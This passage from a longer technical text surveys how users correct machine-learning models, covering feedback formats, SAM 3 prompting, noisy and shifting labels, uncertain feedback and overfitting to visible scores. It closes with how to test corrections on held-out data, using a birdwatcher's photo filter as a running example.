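Someone correcting a model's output can give more or less detail. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, analysed feedback from 136 people who checked descriptions of short videos. Suppose the description says that someone is carrying bags of books upstairs, but they are carrying paper towels. Depending on their group, participants could:

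- answer "no" (yes/no)
- mark "bags of books" (error selection)
- replace those words with "paper towels" (error correction)
- write a new description (free text).

Participants had 30 minutes for up to 100 clips, and half of the descriptions contained errors. Yes/no answers were fastest, followed by error selection. Error correction and free text took longest, with no significant difference between them. Everyone sped up, mostly after the first 25 clips.

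The researchers scored quality by splitting each description into parts, such as the person, the action and the object, and counting how many the participant handled correctly. Free text scored highest overall, but the scoring favored it because participants could earn extra credit for adding accurate details, while a yes/no answer could earn only 0 or 1.

Quality held up for the first three-quarters of the session and then fell. It fell most for free text, which went from the highest score to below both error selection and error correction. By then people were also spending less time on free text than on corrections. Shahriari and colleagues attribute this to fatigue and boredom, which seems likely, though the time limit may also have made people rush. The participants also had no stake in the model, and a person building a filter for their own use might stay careful for longer. For long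 sessions of paid or volunteer labelling, the results favour asking for free text early and moving to error correction before people tire.

### Did the models learn from the feedback?

Shahriari and colleagues then fine-tuned two video-and-text models to judge whether a description was accurate. They also had a language model, Llama 3, rewrite the three simpler kinds of feedback as full sentences, to see whether the sentences could replace free text.

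| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | After rewriting | Video-LLaVA | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – | 40% | – |
| Yes/no | 80% | 78% | 65% | 26% |
| Error selection | 80% | 76% | 57% | 39% |
| Error correction | 84% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| Free text | 90% | – | 75% | – |

More detailed feedback seems to produce better models, but the test used only ten clips, which weakens that conclusion. If each clip counts once, a model that gets eight right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 44% to 97%. Figures such as 84% are impossible with one answer per clip, so the researchers must have used several feedback entries for each clip or averaged several runs. Neither makes up for the small number of clips, and the ranking of the four forms of feedback could easily change with different clips.

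The other problem is that the test prompts included the feedback. For the paper towels, the prompt contained the wrong description, the user's "no" and a question about whether the description was accurate. A model could get this right by copying the user's answer without using the video. The results show that models can use a correction in the prompt, but not that they learned to judge new clips by themselves. Testing that would require leaving the feedback out of the prompt.

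The rewriting results make sense given the information Llama 3 received. Error correction supplied the right words, so Llama 3 only had to put them in a sentence. With a bare "no", it had to guess both what was wrong and what should replace it, so it might have written that the person was carrying a suitcase. For Video-LLaVA, these guesses were worse than no feedback. If a user has left something out, a system should prompt the user for it instead of having a language model make it up.

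Real free text doesn't always help either. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that a large model's revisions of answers did better without user feedback than with it. An earlier experiment, scored by a reward model, had a similar result. The scoring may partly explain that result, since a reward model can score a generally good answer higher than one that does what a particular user asked.

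A correction can also be detailed and still leave the user's preferences unclear. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves this for systems that represent a user's preferences as a weighted sum of features. When a user corrects a robot's route, the system learns that the corrected route is better than the original one from the same starting place. Suppose a delivery robot starts some trips on wet grass and others on a dry path, and only the starting place determines whether it tracks mud indoors. Each correction compares two muddy trips or two clean ones, so no number of corrections shows how much the user minds mud. The system can learn this by asking the user to compare a muddy trip with a clean one. However, the proof assumes that the system has every possible comparison, and a real user will make only a few.

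### One example, many objects

SAM 3, a system from Meta that outlines objects in images and videos, accepts all three forms of correction, through noun phrases, example boxes and clicks (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025). A birdwatcher with a photograph of a crowded beach could type "gull", and SAM 3 would try to outline every gull. If it missed some young brown ones, the birdwatcher could draw a box around one as a positive example, and SAM 3 would look for others like it. If it wrongly outlined terns, a box around one of them, marked as a negative example, would help to remove the others too. If an outline cut off a gull's wing, a click on the wing would fix only that outline.

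An example can change SAM 3's decision about every object in the picture because the network uses it before deciding which objects match. SAM 3 converts the example's box into numbers that represent its position, whether it is positive or negative, and what the object inside looks like. It adds these to the numbers for the noun phrase and combines them with the features of the whole image. A click goes to a different part of the network, which redraws the outline of one object that SAM 3 has already found.

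Carion and colleagues measured the difference with a simulated user who started from a noun phrase and then corrected mistakes. Their score, out of 100, combines how well the outlines match with how reliably the model detects whether the object is present. After three example boxes, the score was 21.6 points higher than with the phrase alone and 2.0 points higher than when the simulated user fixed three objects one at a time. The second gap is small partly because each individual fix was ideal. An example should help more when the model has missed thirty gulls on a beach than when it has missed two.

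The score stopped rising after four examples, because more examples don't fix a badly drawn outline. Switching to individual fixes at that point raised the score further.

In another test, the model found objects much better when given a single example box than when given a phrase. On three image collections, it scored 55 to 63 out of 100 with phrases, 76 to 82 with examples, and 78 to 82 with both. The comparison favours examples because each box came from the correct answers for the same image, which revealed the location of one object. Every test image also contained the object, so the test did not measure whether the model, given a phrase, could recognise that nothing matched.

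The birdwatcher can reuse a phrase on the next photograph without drawing anything, whereas the example box works only within the current image or video. Both corrections are temporary because neither changes the model's weights. A lasting correction requires fine-tuning the model. On a collection of specialised images, training on ten examples per category raised SAM 3's score from 15.2 to 36.5.

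The forms must also agree. Carion and colleagues say the model's behaviour is undefined if a user types "fish" and then draws an example box around only a tail. The user should change the phrase instead.

### Matching the form to the mistake

The times in the table below come from different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the effort involved. The figure for labels is the 15-minute filter session divided by the 133 comments people reviewed. The figure for comparisons comes from the study that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, and the figure for sliders comes from SMILY's activity logs. For regions, the only direct comparison is the price of the work.

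| Form of correction | What the user must know | Time per correction | How far it generalises | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label or example | Whether this item is right | About 7 seconds per comment | To similar items | The model learns something else the examples share |
| Comparison | Which of two outputs is better | About 2 seconds, when made in groups | To other outputs, through a reward model | Both outputs are bad, or the better one is also longer |
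| Region of an input | Which part should or should not count | About three times the price of a label | To items with the same shortcut | The attribution map changes but the behaviour doesn't |
| Fix to one output | What is wrong and what would be right | Longer than a yes/no answer | To that output only, unless someone trains on it | The same mistake returns elsewhere |
| Concept slider or override | The name of the property and how much of it is present | About 15 seconds per slider round | To one search or item, unless the system saves it | The concept brings another property with it |
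| Prompt | A general description | About 5 minutes for a nearly finished filter | To everything the model thinks fits | The model understands the words differently |
| Keyword rule | The exact words to look for | Filters still improving after 15 minutes | To every item with those words | It misses other wordings and catches harmless uses |

Misunderstandings are hard to avoid because the user may not have settled on what a word means either. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, give the example of judging essays by "originality", which could mean new ideas or an unusual style or structure. People may notice the difference only when they see how a system has applied the word. Their system therefore estimates how many reasonable meanings a description has and asks questions when there are too many.

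Together, these studies suggest a rule for combining the forms of correction. None of them tested the whole rule, so the order it gives is a starting point.

1. Begin with whatever the user can already express. Use a prompt for a clear general preference, a word list for a single topic, and about 20 labels for something they can recognise but not describe.
2. Look at several mistakes together before correcting any of them. If the user can name what they have in common, correct by concept. If the cause is in one part of each item, mark that part. If the items are alike in a way the user can't describe, add an example, and look for a counterexample that has the suspected shortcut but the opposite label.
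3. Fix items individually when their mistakes have nothing in common.
4. Change to another form when, say, two rounds of correction bring no improvement on held-out items.

A birdwatcher who wants a filter for "restful" photographs would start by labelling some examples. From these labels, a language model might suggest the description "calm water and few birds". If the filter then rejected several peaceful pictures of large flocks asleep on a beach, the birdwatcher could change "few birds" to "little movement". If the filter still rejected a single foggy photograph, the birdwatcher would only need to change its label.

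## Inconsistent, noisy and short-sighted corrections

Changing the label of a foggy photograph helps the filter only if the new label is right. A birdwatcher can click the wrong button, change their mind about what "restful" means, disagree with someone who shares the collection, or answer "yes" when they can't tell. A correction can also be right for one photograph but make the model worse overall. The remedies for these problems conflict, so it matters which one has occurred. For example, averaging repeated labels removes slips, but if the birdwatcher has changed their mind, it pulls the labels back towards their old view.

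| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | The same person answers differently on a second look, with no pattern | More time, fewer items at once, repeated labels |
| Changing criteria | Later labels for one kind of item differ from earlier ones | Group similar items and relabel the whole group |
| Disagreement between people | Each person is consistent, but they differ from one another | Clarify the question, or keep the views separate |
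| Forced certainty | Answers vary most where the evidence is hidden or borderline | Accept "can't tell" or a probability |
| Short-sighted fixes | The score the user watches rises, but the score on unseen items doesn't | Let the data outweigh a fix, and test on unseen items |
| Echoes | Answers follow the values on the screen | Count only what the user adds to those values |

### Slips

People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, Tegen, Davidsson and Persson gave 18 volunteers four seconds to label the pictures in each set as cats or dogs. Each set had one, three, six or nine pictures, so volunteers had less than half a second per picture in the largest sets. Once a classifier had enough labels, it pre-selected an answer for each picture, which the volunteer could change.

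As the sets of pictures grew, the volunteers' labels became less accurate, and so did the classifiers trained on them. The classifiers lost less accuracy when the system showed only the pictures they classified with low confidence, on average 62% of the total. These classifiers were right on 85% of the hidden pictures and 64% of those shown, so about one hidden picture in seven had an error that nobody could correct. When volunteers saw one picture at a time, hiding some of them did not help.

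Tegen and colleagues also simulated a user who always answered correctly. The simulation gave similar results to real people for sets of one or three pictures, but better results for sets of six, especially at first. Many of the methods in earlier sections have been tested only with simulated users, so their results may be too optimistic for people working under pressure.

Taking the majority of several labels reduces slips. If three people each mislabel 20% of photographs, independently of one another, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them slip or all three do:

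3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

If three people independently choose between two labels for each example, and each is wrong 20% of the time, taking the majority label reduces the error rate to 10.4% but takes three times the work. However, errors are often not independent. Young gulls are brown, so many people mistake them for some other bird, and the majority label can then be wrong too.

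| How the errors arise | One label | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| Half shared, half independent | 20% | 13.1% | 11.0% |
| All shared | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, everyone mislabels the same 10% of photographs, and each person gets another 10% wrong by chance. The error rate can't fall below 10%, however many people vote. Asking one person three times in a row probably gives a result closer to the bottom row, because they will remember their first answer.

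Systematic errors do more damage in training than random ones. If a birdwatcher mislabels a random 20% of photographs, white gulls still get the label "gull" 80% of the time. A classifier trained on plenty of these photographs will give "gull" a probability of about 0.8, which is above one half, so its answer is still right. If the mislabelled 20% are all young brown gulls, the classifier learns that brown gulls are not gulls, and more labels from the same person increase its confidence in that wrong answer.

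### Criteria that change during labelling

A birdwatcher sorting photographs into restful and busy ones may label the first few photographs of flocks asleep on a beach as busy, because they contain hundreds of birds, and later decide that sleeping flocks are restful. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this change "concept evolution". Each label matched what the birdwatcher meant at the time, but together the labels are inconsistent.

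Suppose the collection has twelve sleeping flocks, and the birdwatcher labelled the first seven "busy" and the last five "restful". A classifier that recognises sleeping flocks will give them a probability of about 5/12, or 0.42, of being restful. It therefore rejects them, although the birdwatcher now wants them accepted. To fix this with ordinary labels, the birdwatcher has to remember the earlier flocks, find all seven and relabel them one by one.

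Structured labelling lets people sort items into groups as they label. The birdwatcher would put the flocks in a group, tag it "asleep" and place it under "busy" for now. Moving the group to "restful" later would change all its labels at once. According to course slides from the University of Washington, grouping and tagging make people's labelling decisions visible, and moving, merging and splitting groups help them revise those decisions.

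Across five experiments, including a controlled lab study, Kulesza and colleagues showed the effects of concept evolution and found that people labelled more consistently with structured labelling than with ordinary labelling. People can consistently apply a poor criterion, so consistent labels are not necessarily accurate. But they at least give the model one criterion to learn, and the groups make that criterion easier to see.

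Letting people postpone a decision also helps. Tegen and colleagues describe earlier work on an "oracle epiphany" model, in which a person declines to label a puzzling kind of item until they have seen enough examples to know what they think. If a system requires a label for the first sleeping flock, the birdwatcher may soon want to change it.

### Disagreement between people

Suppose two birdwatchers label the same photographs as restful or busy and agree on 68% of them. They may share a criterion but apply it carelessly, or they may be careful but use different criteria. Asking each of them to label the photographs again, once they have forgotten their first answers, shows which it is.

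| What is going on | Agreement with each other | Agreement with their own earlier labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same criterion, each slips on 20% | 68% | 68% |
| No slips, criteria differ on 32% | 68% | 100% |

In the top row, two labels match if both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), whether they come from two people or from one person on two occasions. Majority voting would help there, but in the bottom row it would only impose the more popular criterion, as a pooled reward model imposes the preferences of most raters.

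Poor instructions are a common cause of the second pattern. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, point out that complete guidelines are hard to write even for a category that seems simple, and that people interpret incomplete ones differently. Screening workers or looking for careless work does not solve this problem and can get honest workers rejected. A better first step is to look at the items people disagree about. If most are sleeping flocks, adding a sentence about sleeping flocks to the guidelines may resolve the disagreement.

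Some disagreement will remain after any clarification, because people want different things. Even trained raters agreed only moderately about personalised chatbot answers, as reported earlier. A tool with one user should follow that user's labels. The builders of a shared tool have to choose between one policy for everyone and separate models. If they average the labels, they choose one policy without anyone having discussed it.

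### Doubt forced into yes or no

The birdwatcher who raised "webbed feet" from 0.3 to 1 for the gull in long grass could see a webbed foot. Usually the view is less clear. If the control accepts only yes or no, a birdwatcher who is 70% sure still has to pick one.

| Value for webbed feet | Probability of "gull" |
|---|---|
| Model's own estimate, 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Forced "no", 0 | 0.31 |
| Forced "yes", 1 | 0.77 |
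| The user's real view, 0.7 | 0.65 |
| "Can't tell", entered as 0.5 | 0.55 |

The last row shows a less obvious mistake. A birdwatcher who can't see the feet adds no information, but replacing the model's estimate of 0.3 with 0.5 changes the output from "not gull" to "gull". The system should keep the model's estimate when the birdwatcher answers "can't tell".

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, tested how well concept-based models handle corrections from unsure users. They first simulated this uncertainty on chest X-rays and a task of adding handwritten digits. Models trained only on labels with no uncertainty gained much less from corrections that were even slightly uncertain. A network trained only on zeros and ones may not have learned to respond sensibly to 0.7. Training on uncertain labels made the models more robust, even when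 the user's uncertainty differed from that in training, but too much uncertainty in the training labels was harmful.

Collins and colleagues then turned to photographs of birds. The original labellers had marked each answer as a guess, probable or definite, but nobody knows what probability they meant by "probable". The researchers tried several values, and the choice sometimes changed the model's accuracy dramatically. The results also depended on which options the doubt applied to. Someone who marks "dagger-shaped" as the probable shape of a bill may be torn between dagger-shaped and pointed, but sure that it isn't rounded. Spreading their doubt over every bill shape made the corrections much less useful.

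One study sought more precise answers from 89 people recruited online, each of whom described two birds. For each of 28 properties, such as wing colour, participants selected the plausible options and dragged a bar to show how likely each one was, producing 4,984 sets of probabilities in total. Existing models performed poorly with these answers. Some uncertain answers corrected a wrong identification, while others made a correct one wrong. Models trained on the older guess/probably/definitely labels did somewhat better. About half the photographs were ones that the models had repeatedly got wrong, so the models might do better on ordinary photographs.

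Probabilities are only useful if people's confidence matches how often they are right. For a well-calibrated person, about 70% of the statements they make with 70% confidence are true. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, partly because they correctly gave zero to many rare options, such as purple, but a few did very badly. People tended to put small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. Some of these apparent errors may not be real, because the answers were compared with averages for the species, not with the individual photograph.

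A system can partly correct errors this regular. If a user is right nine times in ten when they say "100%", the system can treat that answer as 90%. But collecting probabilities takes longer than collecting labels, so it makes most sense to ask for them only when the answer could change the output.

### Good fixes that make the model worse

A user can know the task well, make no slips and still fail to improve the model. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied this with classifiers that label texts as positive or negative. Users chose which words the classifier should use.

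They first asked how people make such choices. A hundred crowd workers judged 56 words from film reviews. For each word they saw ten short extracts and two scores, supposedly the model's performance with and without the word. The scores were invented so that some of them contradicted common sense. For "amazing", the screen showed 52 with the word and 94 without it. The fitted rule for keeping a word was

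log-odds = −1.30 + 1.06 × score difference + 3.46 × strength of feeling − 0.62 × (score difference × strength of feeling)

with the score difference and the word's strength of feeling put on comparable scales. People therefore relied on their own knowledge of the word about three times as much as on the score. They took longer when the two conflicted.

Next, 25 people with machine-learning training did the same with real models. Each started with a classifier that had been trained on 400 reviews and used about 6,460 words and short phrases. They judged the 56 most informative words. After every removal, the system retrained the model and tested it on a development set of 100 other reviews, so participants could see the effect. The researchers kept back 2,500 more reviews that nobody saw.

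| Score (F1) | Before | After 56 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Development set, which participants could watch | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Unseen reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

Participants saw their models improve, but the models did no better on unseen reviews. Wu and colleagues report an average fall of 0.011 on those reviews, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.230). That p-value doesn't quite match their other figures, because a fall of that size with a standard deviation of 0.019 across 25 people would normally indicate a small but real loss.

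With only 100 reviews in the development set, a rise of 0.04 is roughly four reviews. Suppose that removing "plot" changes the model's answer on three of them, two for the better. The score rises, so the removal looks sensible. On 2,500 unseen reviews, the same removal might change 75 answers, about half of them for the better. Someone who makes 56 such decisions has many chances to keep changes that were only lucky. This can happen even to people who aren't trying to raise the score, and these participants rated the score's importance at only 1.96 out of 5. Among those who did improve their models on unseen reviews, scores rose and fell along the way, and the researchers found nothing that distinguished their choices.

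To see whether the result depended on this set-up, Wu and colleagues simulated users 97,200 times. The simulated users chose their edits by their knowledge of words, the development score or a mixture of both. The simulations covered three ways of editing words, three learning algorithms, and film reviews, tweets and emails. None of the three decision rules reliably improved results on unseen text. Editing helped slightly with 500 texts, had no clear effect with 1,000 and did slight harm with 5,000. Editing also helped models that had been simplified so severely that they performed badly with or without it.

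Wu and colleagues limit their conclusions and say explicitly that they are not claiming interactive machine learning fails. They studied one kind of correction on simple binary classification tasks. The participants had no stake in the models and might have behaved differently with their own data. They saw scores and extracts but no explanation of how the model worked, and the model incorporated every decision in full. The simulations took each word's sentiment strength from a dictionary that ignores context. It treats "Oscar" as neutral, for example, although the word is often high praise in a film review.

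Their results suggest some remedies. A system can show how a change affects the whole task instead of one word at a time, and it can treat the user's decisions as evidence instead of orders. Users may also achieve more by checking the training data and looking for patterns in the model's mistakes. The CueFlik experiments showed that an undo function helps too, but only if users have a reliable score for deciding when to undo. A later section explains how to set data aside for this score.

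### When imperfect advice about words still helps

An earlier study was more encouraging. In *End-User Feature Labeling*, Das, Moore and colleagues (2013) asked 43 people with no background in machine learning to help sort messages about computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space. Each person had twelve minutes to read 24 labelled messages and highlight any text that would help identify the topic. They highlighted an average of 32 words or phrases each, about 40% of which were new to the system, such as "cold" together with "flu".

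The researchers compared these choices with those of a program that used the labels of the whole collection to pick the most informative words. The program's choices were statistically better and gave F1 scores up to about 0.10 higher. But its top word for medicine was "writes", which no participant chose. The word may have separated the topics in that collection, but it has nothing to do with medicine, so leaving it out may be better advice than the test scores indicate.

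Whether the participants' advice helped depended on the algorithm. All the methods that learned only from labelled messages improved when they used everything people had highlighted. Two methods tolerated poor advice best. One gives more weight to training messages that resemble the new message and whose topic fits the highlighted words in it. The other, a version of naive Bayes, treats each piece of advice as a few imaginary examples.

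That second approach is easy to follow with photo captions. Suppose a birdwatcher says that "harbour" is a sign of a gull, and the system adds five imaginary appearances of the word to the gull captions. It also starts every word with one appearance in each class, so that no count is zero. (Assume that both classes contain the same total number of words.)

| Real captions with "harbour" | Count for "gull" | Count for "not gull" | The word points towards |
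|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 6 | 1 | Gull, by 6 to 1 |
| 2 gull, 4 not gull | 8 | 5 | Gull, by 1.6 to 1 |
| 10 gull, 20 not gull | 16 | 21 | Not gull, by 1.3 to 1 |

The advice has a strong effect when there is little data, and real captions gradually outweigh it if it was wrong.

Other algorithms were more sensitive to flaws in people's advice. Some also used unlabelled messages, and one of them, a support vector machine, did worse with people's advice than a basic version with no advice. Generalized expectation came last because the highlighted words were its only guidance. With the program's ideal words, it had been the best method on two of six collections. An algorithm that performs best in a test with perfect advice can therefore be a poor choice for real users.

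Three differences may help reconcile the two studies. Das and colleagues had 24 training messages, while Wu and colleagues had 400 reviews, and in the simulations, editing also helped most when data were scarce. This fits the email experiments in an earlier section, where naming words helped the weak classifier far more than the strong one. The people in Das's study also added knowledge that the system lacked, while those in Wu's could only remove words. Finally, in the algorithms that coped best with bad advice, labelled messages could outweigh it, whereas the model in Wu's study could no longer use a deleted word.

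### Counting the same evidence twice

Tegen's volunteers often left the classifier's pre-selected label unchanged. The system stored it as a human label even if they had not had time to look at the picture, so the classifier trained on its own guess as if a person had confirmed it.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, studied a more general version of this problem. A system shows the user a pattern it has found in the data, and the user repeats part of it in their feedback. If the system treats that feedback as independent evidence, it counts the same data twice.

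The effect can be large. Suppose the system estimates a 0.70 probability that a word is useful, and the user, who has no view of their own, leaves the slider where it is. The odds are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33 to 1. If the system treats the user's answer as new evidence, it multiplies these odds by 2.33, which raises the probability to 0.84. If it then shows 0.84 and the user leaves that alone too, the next estimate is 0.97, even though the user has added no information.

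The correction assumes that the user combined two things sensibly, namely what the screen showed and what they already knew. Dividing one out leaves the other:

strength of the user's own evidence = odds the user gave ÷ odds the screen showed

The system then updates its estimate with this figure instead of the raw answer.

| Screen showed | User answered | Estimate, answer taken at face value | Estimate after correction |
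|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

For a single word, the corrected estimate is the user's answer. The correction removes the false boost when the user agrees, and gives more weight to the user when they disagree. The last row uses real averages from the experiment for the word "recommend". The model had little evidence that this word mattered in product reviews, but people knew that it did.

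The task was to predict star ratings for kitchen products from the words in reviews. The model had 500 training reviews, and 48 participants used sliders to say how likely each of 70 words was to be relevant. The researchers excluded three participants who had rushed or skipped most questions. The sliders started at zero for 23 of the remaining participants and at the model's estimates for the other 22. The table shows the average squared error on 4,649 other reviews, so lower is better.

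| Feedback | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.835 |
| Sliders started at zero, answers at face value | 1.749 |
| Sliders started at the model's estimates, answers at face value | 1.744 |
| The same answers after correction | 1.705 |

The correction improved the predictions for all 22 people who saw the model's estimates, and increased the benefit of their feedback by slightly less than half. The average gain from the correction was larger for people who said they had considered the estimates than for those who said they mostly hadn't.

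Echoes may not explain the whole gain, though. People who largely ignored the estimates also benefited, perhaps because the correction gives more weight to any disagreement. The correction can also discard real evidence. If someone ignores the screen and independently arrives at 0.70, their agreement should count, but the formula treats it as an echo. People also do not combine evidence as neatly as the formula assumes, and may anchor on the slider's starting position.

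Daee and colleagues tested only one round of feedback. In a longer session, the system would need to record what the screen showed when the user gave each answer. It is simpler to ask for the user's view first, as already suggested to guard against anchoring. For labels, the system can also store "left unchanged" separately from "confirmed".

### How many mistakes an imperfect teacher can cause

The experiments give averages for particular groups of people. There are also mathematical guarantees for discriminative feature feedback, a form of correction that Dasgupta and colleagues proposed in 2018. The model labels a new item and gives an earlier item as the reason, such as "gull, like this one". If the label is wrong, the user gives the right one and names one feature that separates the two items, such as "tern, because unlike that one it has a forked tail".

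The basic version assumes that all items fall into *m* groups, each with a single label, and that one feature is always enough to separate two groups with different labels. The user may break these rules up to *k* times, through a mistake or because an item is a genuine exception, like a patient with a rare condition. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, proves that a simple algorithm then makes at most

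m(m − 1) + mk

mistakes, however many items it sees and however many features exist. It works like this:

1. If a new item fits a rule, give it that rule's label and point to the item that started the rule.
2. If the label is wrong, add a condition to the rule, such as "no forked tail".
3. If an item fits no rule, guess the label of the very first item. If that is wrong, start a new rule from the new item.
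4. Delete any rule that reaches *m* conditions.

A sound rule needs at most one condition for each of the other *m* − 1 groups, so a rule that reaches *m* conditions must have come from bad feedback. Each of the *k* exceptions can spoil or create only one rule, so the algorithm makes at most *m* + *k* rules. Sound rules lead to up to *m* − 1 mistakes each and spoiled ones up to *m*, which adds up to the bound. With five groups, the limit is 20 mistakes if the user is perfect and 35 if there are three exceptions. The guaranteed limit for an earlier algorithm, from 2020, grew with the square of the number of exceptions.

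Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, drop the assumption about groups and allow any kind of user whose possible behaviour the system can describe in advance. If the best algorithm would make at most ten mistakes with a perfect user, an eleventh proves that the user broke the rules at least once, so their system discards everything it has learned and starts again. Each time the user breaks the rules, the system can therefore make about eleven more mistakes. They also prove that for some kinds of user no algorithm can do much better. In their example, the user's hints reveal nothing until the system has collected enough of them about the same earlier item, and if that item had a wrong label, all the hints are useless.

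Learning from labels alone is less fragile in this respect, because each wrong label adds only about one mistake in the long run. But when the user is reliable, explanations can prevent a huge number of mistakes. Bar Oz and colleagues give a case where the right answer depends on a single feature out of infinitely many. A model given only labels might never stop making mistakes. If the user also explains the first mistake by naming the feature, the model is right from then on.

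All these limits describe the worst case, and they are useful only when exceptions are rare. Suppose there are five groups and the birdwatcher's feedback would break the rules on one photograph in five. For 1,000 photographs, *k* is 200 and the bound is 1,020 mistakes, more than the number of photographs. Sabato gives another algorithm for photographs that arrive at random instead of in the most unhelpful order. Its rate of mistakes falls towards the rate of exceptions, here 20%, as the number of photographs grows.

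## Testing whether the model has moved toward the user

After an hour of corrections, the birdwatcher's "restful" filter gets every corrected photograph right. This is weak evidence of its accuracy on the rest of the collection, because the filter learned from those photographs and the birdwatcher kept correcting it until it got them right. The birdwatcher's impression is also unreliable. In experiments described in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), participants thought a system was getting more accurate when it was not. A fair test needs photographs that were not used in the corrections and that the user labeled before seeing the model's answers.

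### What to set up before the first correction

1. Draw photographs at random and divide them into a correction set, a development set for checking progress, and a held-out set. Keep photographs from the same burst together, since a near-copy in the correction set would give the answer away.
2. Have the user label the development and held-out sets without seeing the model's answers. After a break, have them label some of the held-out photographs again, in a different order.
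3. Save a copy of the uncorrected model.
4. Let the user correct the model on the correction set and look at the development score as often as they like.
5. When the corrections are finished, run both models on the held-out set, once.

The second labels show how high a filter can score. Suppose the birdwatcher labels 50 photographs twice and gives the same answer for 45. If the five disagreements come from random slips, each label has about a 5% chance of being wrong, because 0.95² + 0.05² is about 0.90. A filter that matched the birdwatcher's real view perfectly would then agree with only about 95% of the labels, so a filter that scores 94% has almost no room to improve.

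Step 5 allows only one look at the held-out score because people keep changes that raise a score they can see, as in the film-review experiment by Wu, Weld and Heer. If a birdwatcher sees the held-out score and then goes back to correct the filter, the held-out set becomes a second development set, and the next test needs new photographs.

Only the birdwatcher can do this labelling, since nobody else knows what they find restful. Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) warn in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* that users may not be willing to judge even ten test cases. They developed ways to pick the cases most likely to expose a mistake. Even when a classifier was right 80% of the time, their best methods found sets of 5 to 25 items in which it got 80% wrong. Two of the methods also found mistakes that the classifier had made with high confidence.

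Such items belong in the development set, where the user is looking for things to fix. They can't measure accuracy, because a classifier that is right 80% of the time would score only 20% on them. The held-out set has to be a random sample.

### How large a gain can 100 photographs show?

Suppose the corrected filter agrees with the birdwatcher on 80 of 100 held-out photographs. The 95% margin of error is

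1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.078

or about 8 percentage points, so the filter's agreement over the whole collection could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. With 400 photographs the margin falls to 3.9 points, and with 1,600 to 2.0. Halving it takes four times as many labels.

A paired comparison gets more out of the same labels. Both filters classify the same photographs, and the table counts where each was right:

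| | Corrected filter right | Corrected filter wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected filter right | 71 | 1 | 72 |
| Uncorrected filter wrong | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the two scores came from different photographs, the gain of 8 points would have a margin of about 12, and it could easily be luck. The paired test, known as McNemar's test, ignores the 90 photographs on which the filters did equally well. The corrected filter won nine of the other ten. If the corrections had made no difference, each of those ten would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven is

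2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 0.02

A much less convincing result can also produce the same totals. If the corrected filter had fixed 22 photographs and broken 14, it would still have gone from 72 to 80, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 24% of the time. The totals also wouldn't show that the filter now got 14 photographs wrong that it used to get right.

Only the photographs on which the two filters disagree affect the comparison, so the birdwatcher can label just those. If the filters classify 2,000 fresh photographs and disagree on 40, the birdwatcher labels those 40 without knowing which filter gave which answer. Suppose the corrected filter is right on 28 and the old one on 12. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time, but the net gain is 16 photographs in 2,000, or 0.8 percentage points, which may not have been worth an hour's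 work. This method measures the difference between the filters, not how accurate either one is.

### Checks beyond the score

Some outputs, such as a page of search results or a rewritten paragraph, have no right answer. For these, the user can compare the old and new outputs side by side, in shuffled order and with the labels hidden. SMILY's pathologists similarly rated search results without knowing which ones the tools had refined. The user would have to prefer the new output in at least 15 of 20 pairs for luck to be an unlikely explanation.

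Hiding the labels is harder when people use a system for a while. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) presented its study to participants as a comparison of "pre-configured assistant personalities", to hide which assistant adapted to feedback. Several participants using the assistant that did not adapt still noticed that their ratings seemed to have no effect.

Another check is whether the model's answers have changed on cases that the corrections should not have affected. If the birdwatcher corrected only photographs of sleeping flocks, the filter's answers for empty harbours and storms should stay the same. Counting changed answers requires no labels, but even if none of 60 photographs changed, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 5%. Each important group should be checked separately, because after the skin-lesion corrections described earlier, the model raised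 fewer false alarms but missed more cancers.

The user's view may have moved as well. To find out, the birdwatcher can label the held-out set again at the end, without seeing the first labels or the filter's answers. The results might look like this:

| | Agreement with first labels | Agreement with final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected filter | 72% | 70% |
| Corrected filter | 80% | 88% |

The first column shows that the filter moved 8 points towards what the birdwatcher originally wanted. The corrected filter's extra 8 points in the second column come from labels the birdwatcher changed. The birdwatcher may have worked out what "restful" meant and taught it to the filter, or the filter's answers may have influenced the birdwatcher. MOCHA's evaluation used only final labels, so it could not separate the change in the filter from the change in the labels.

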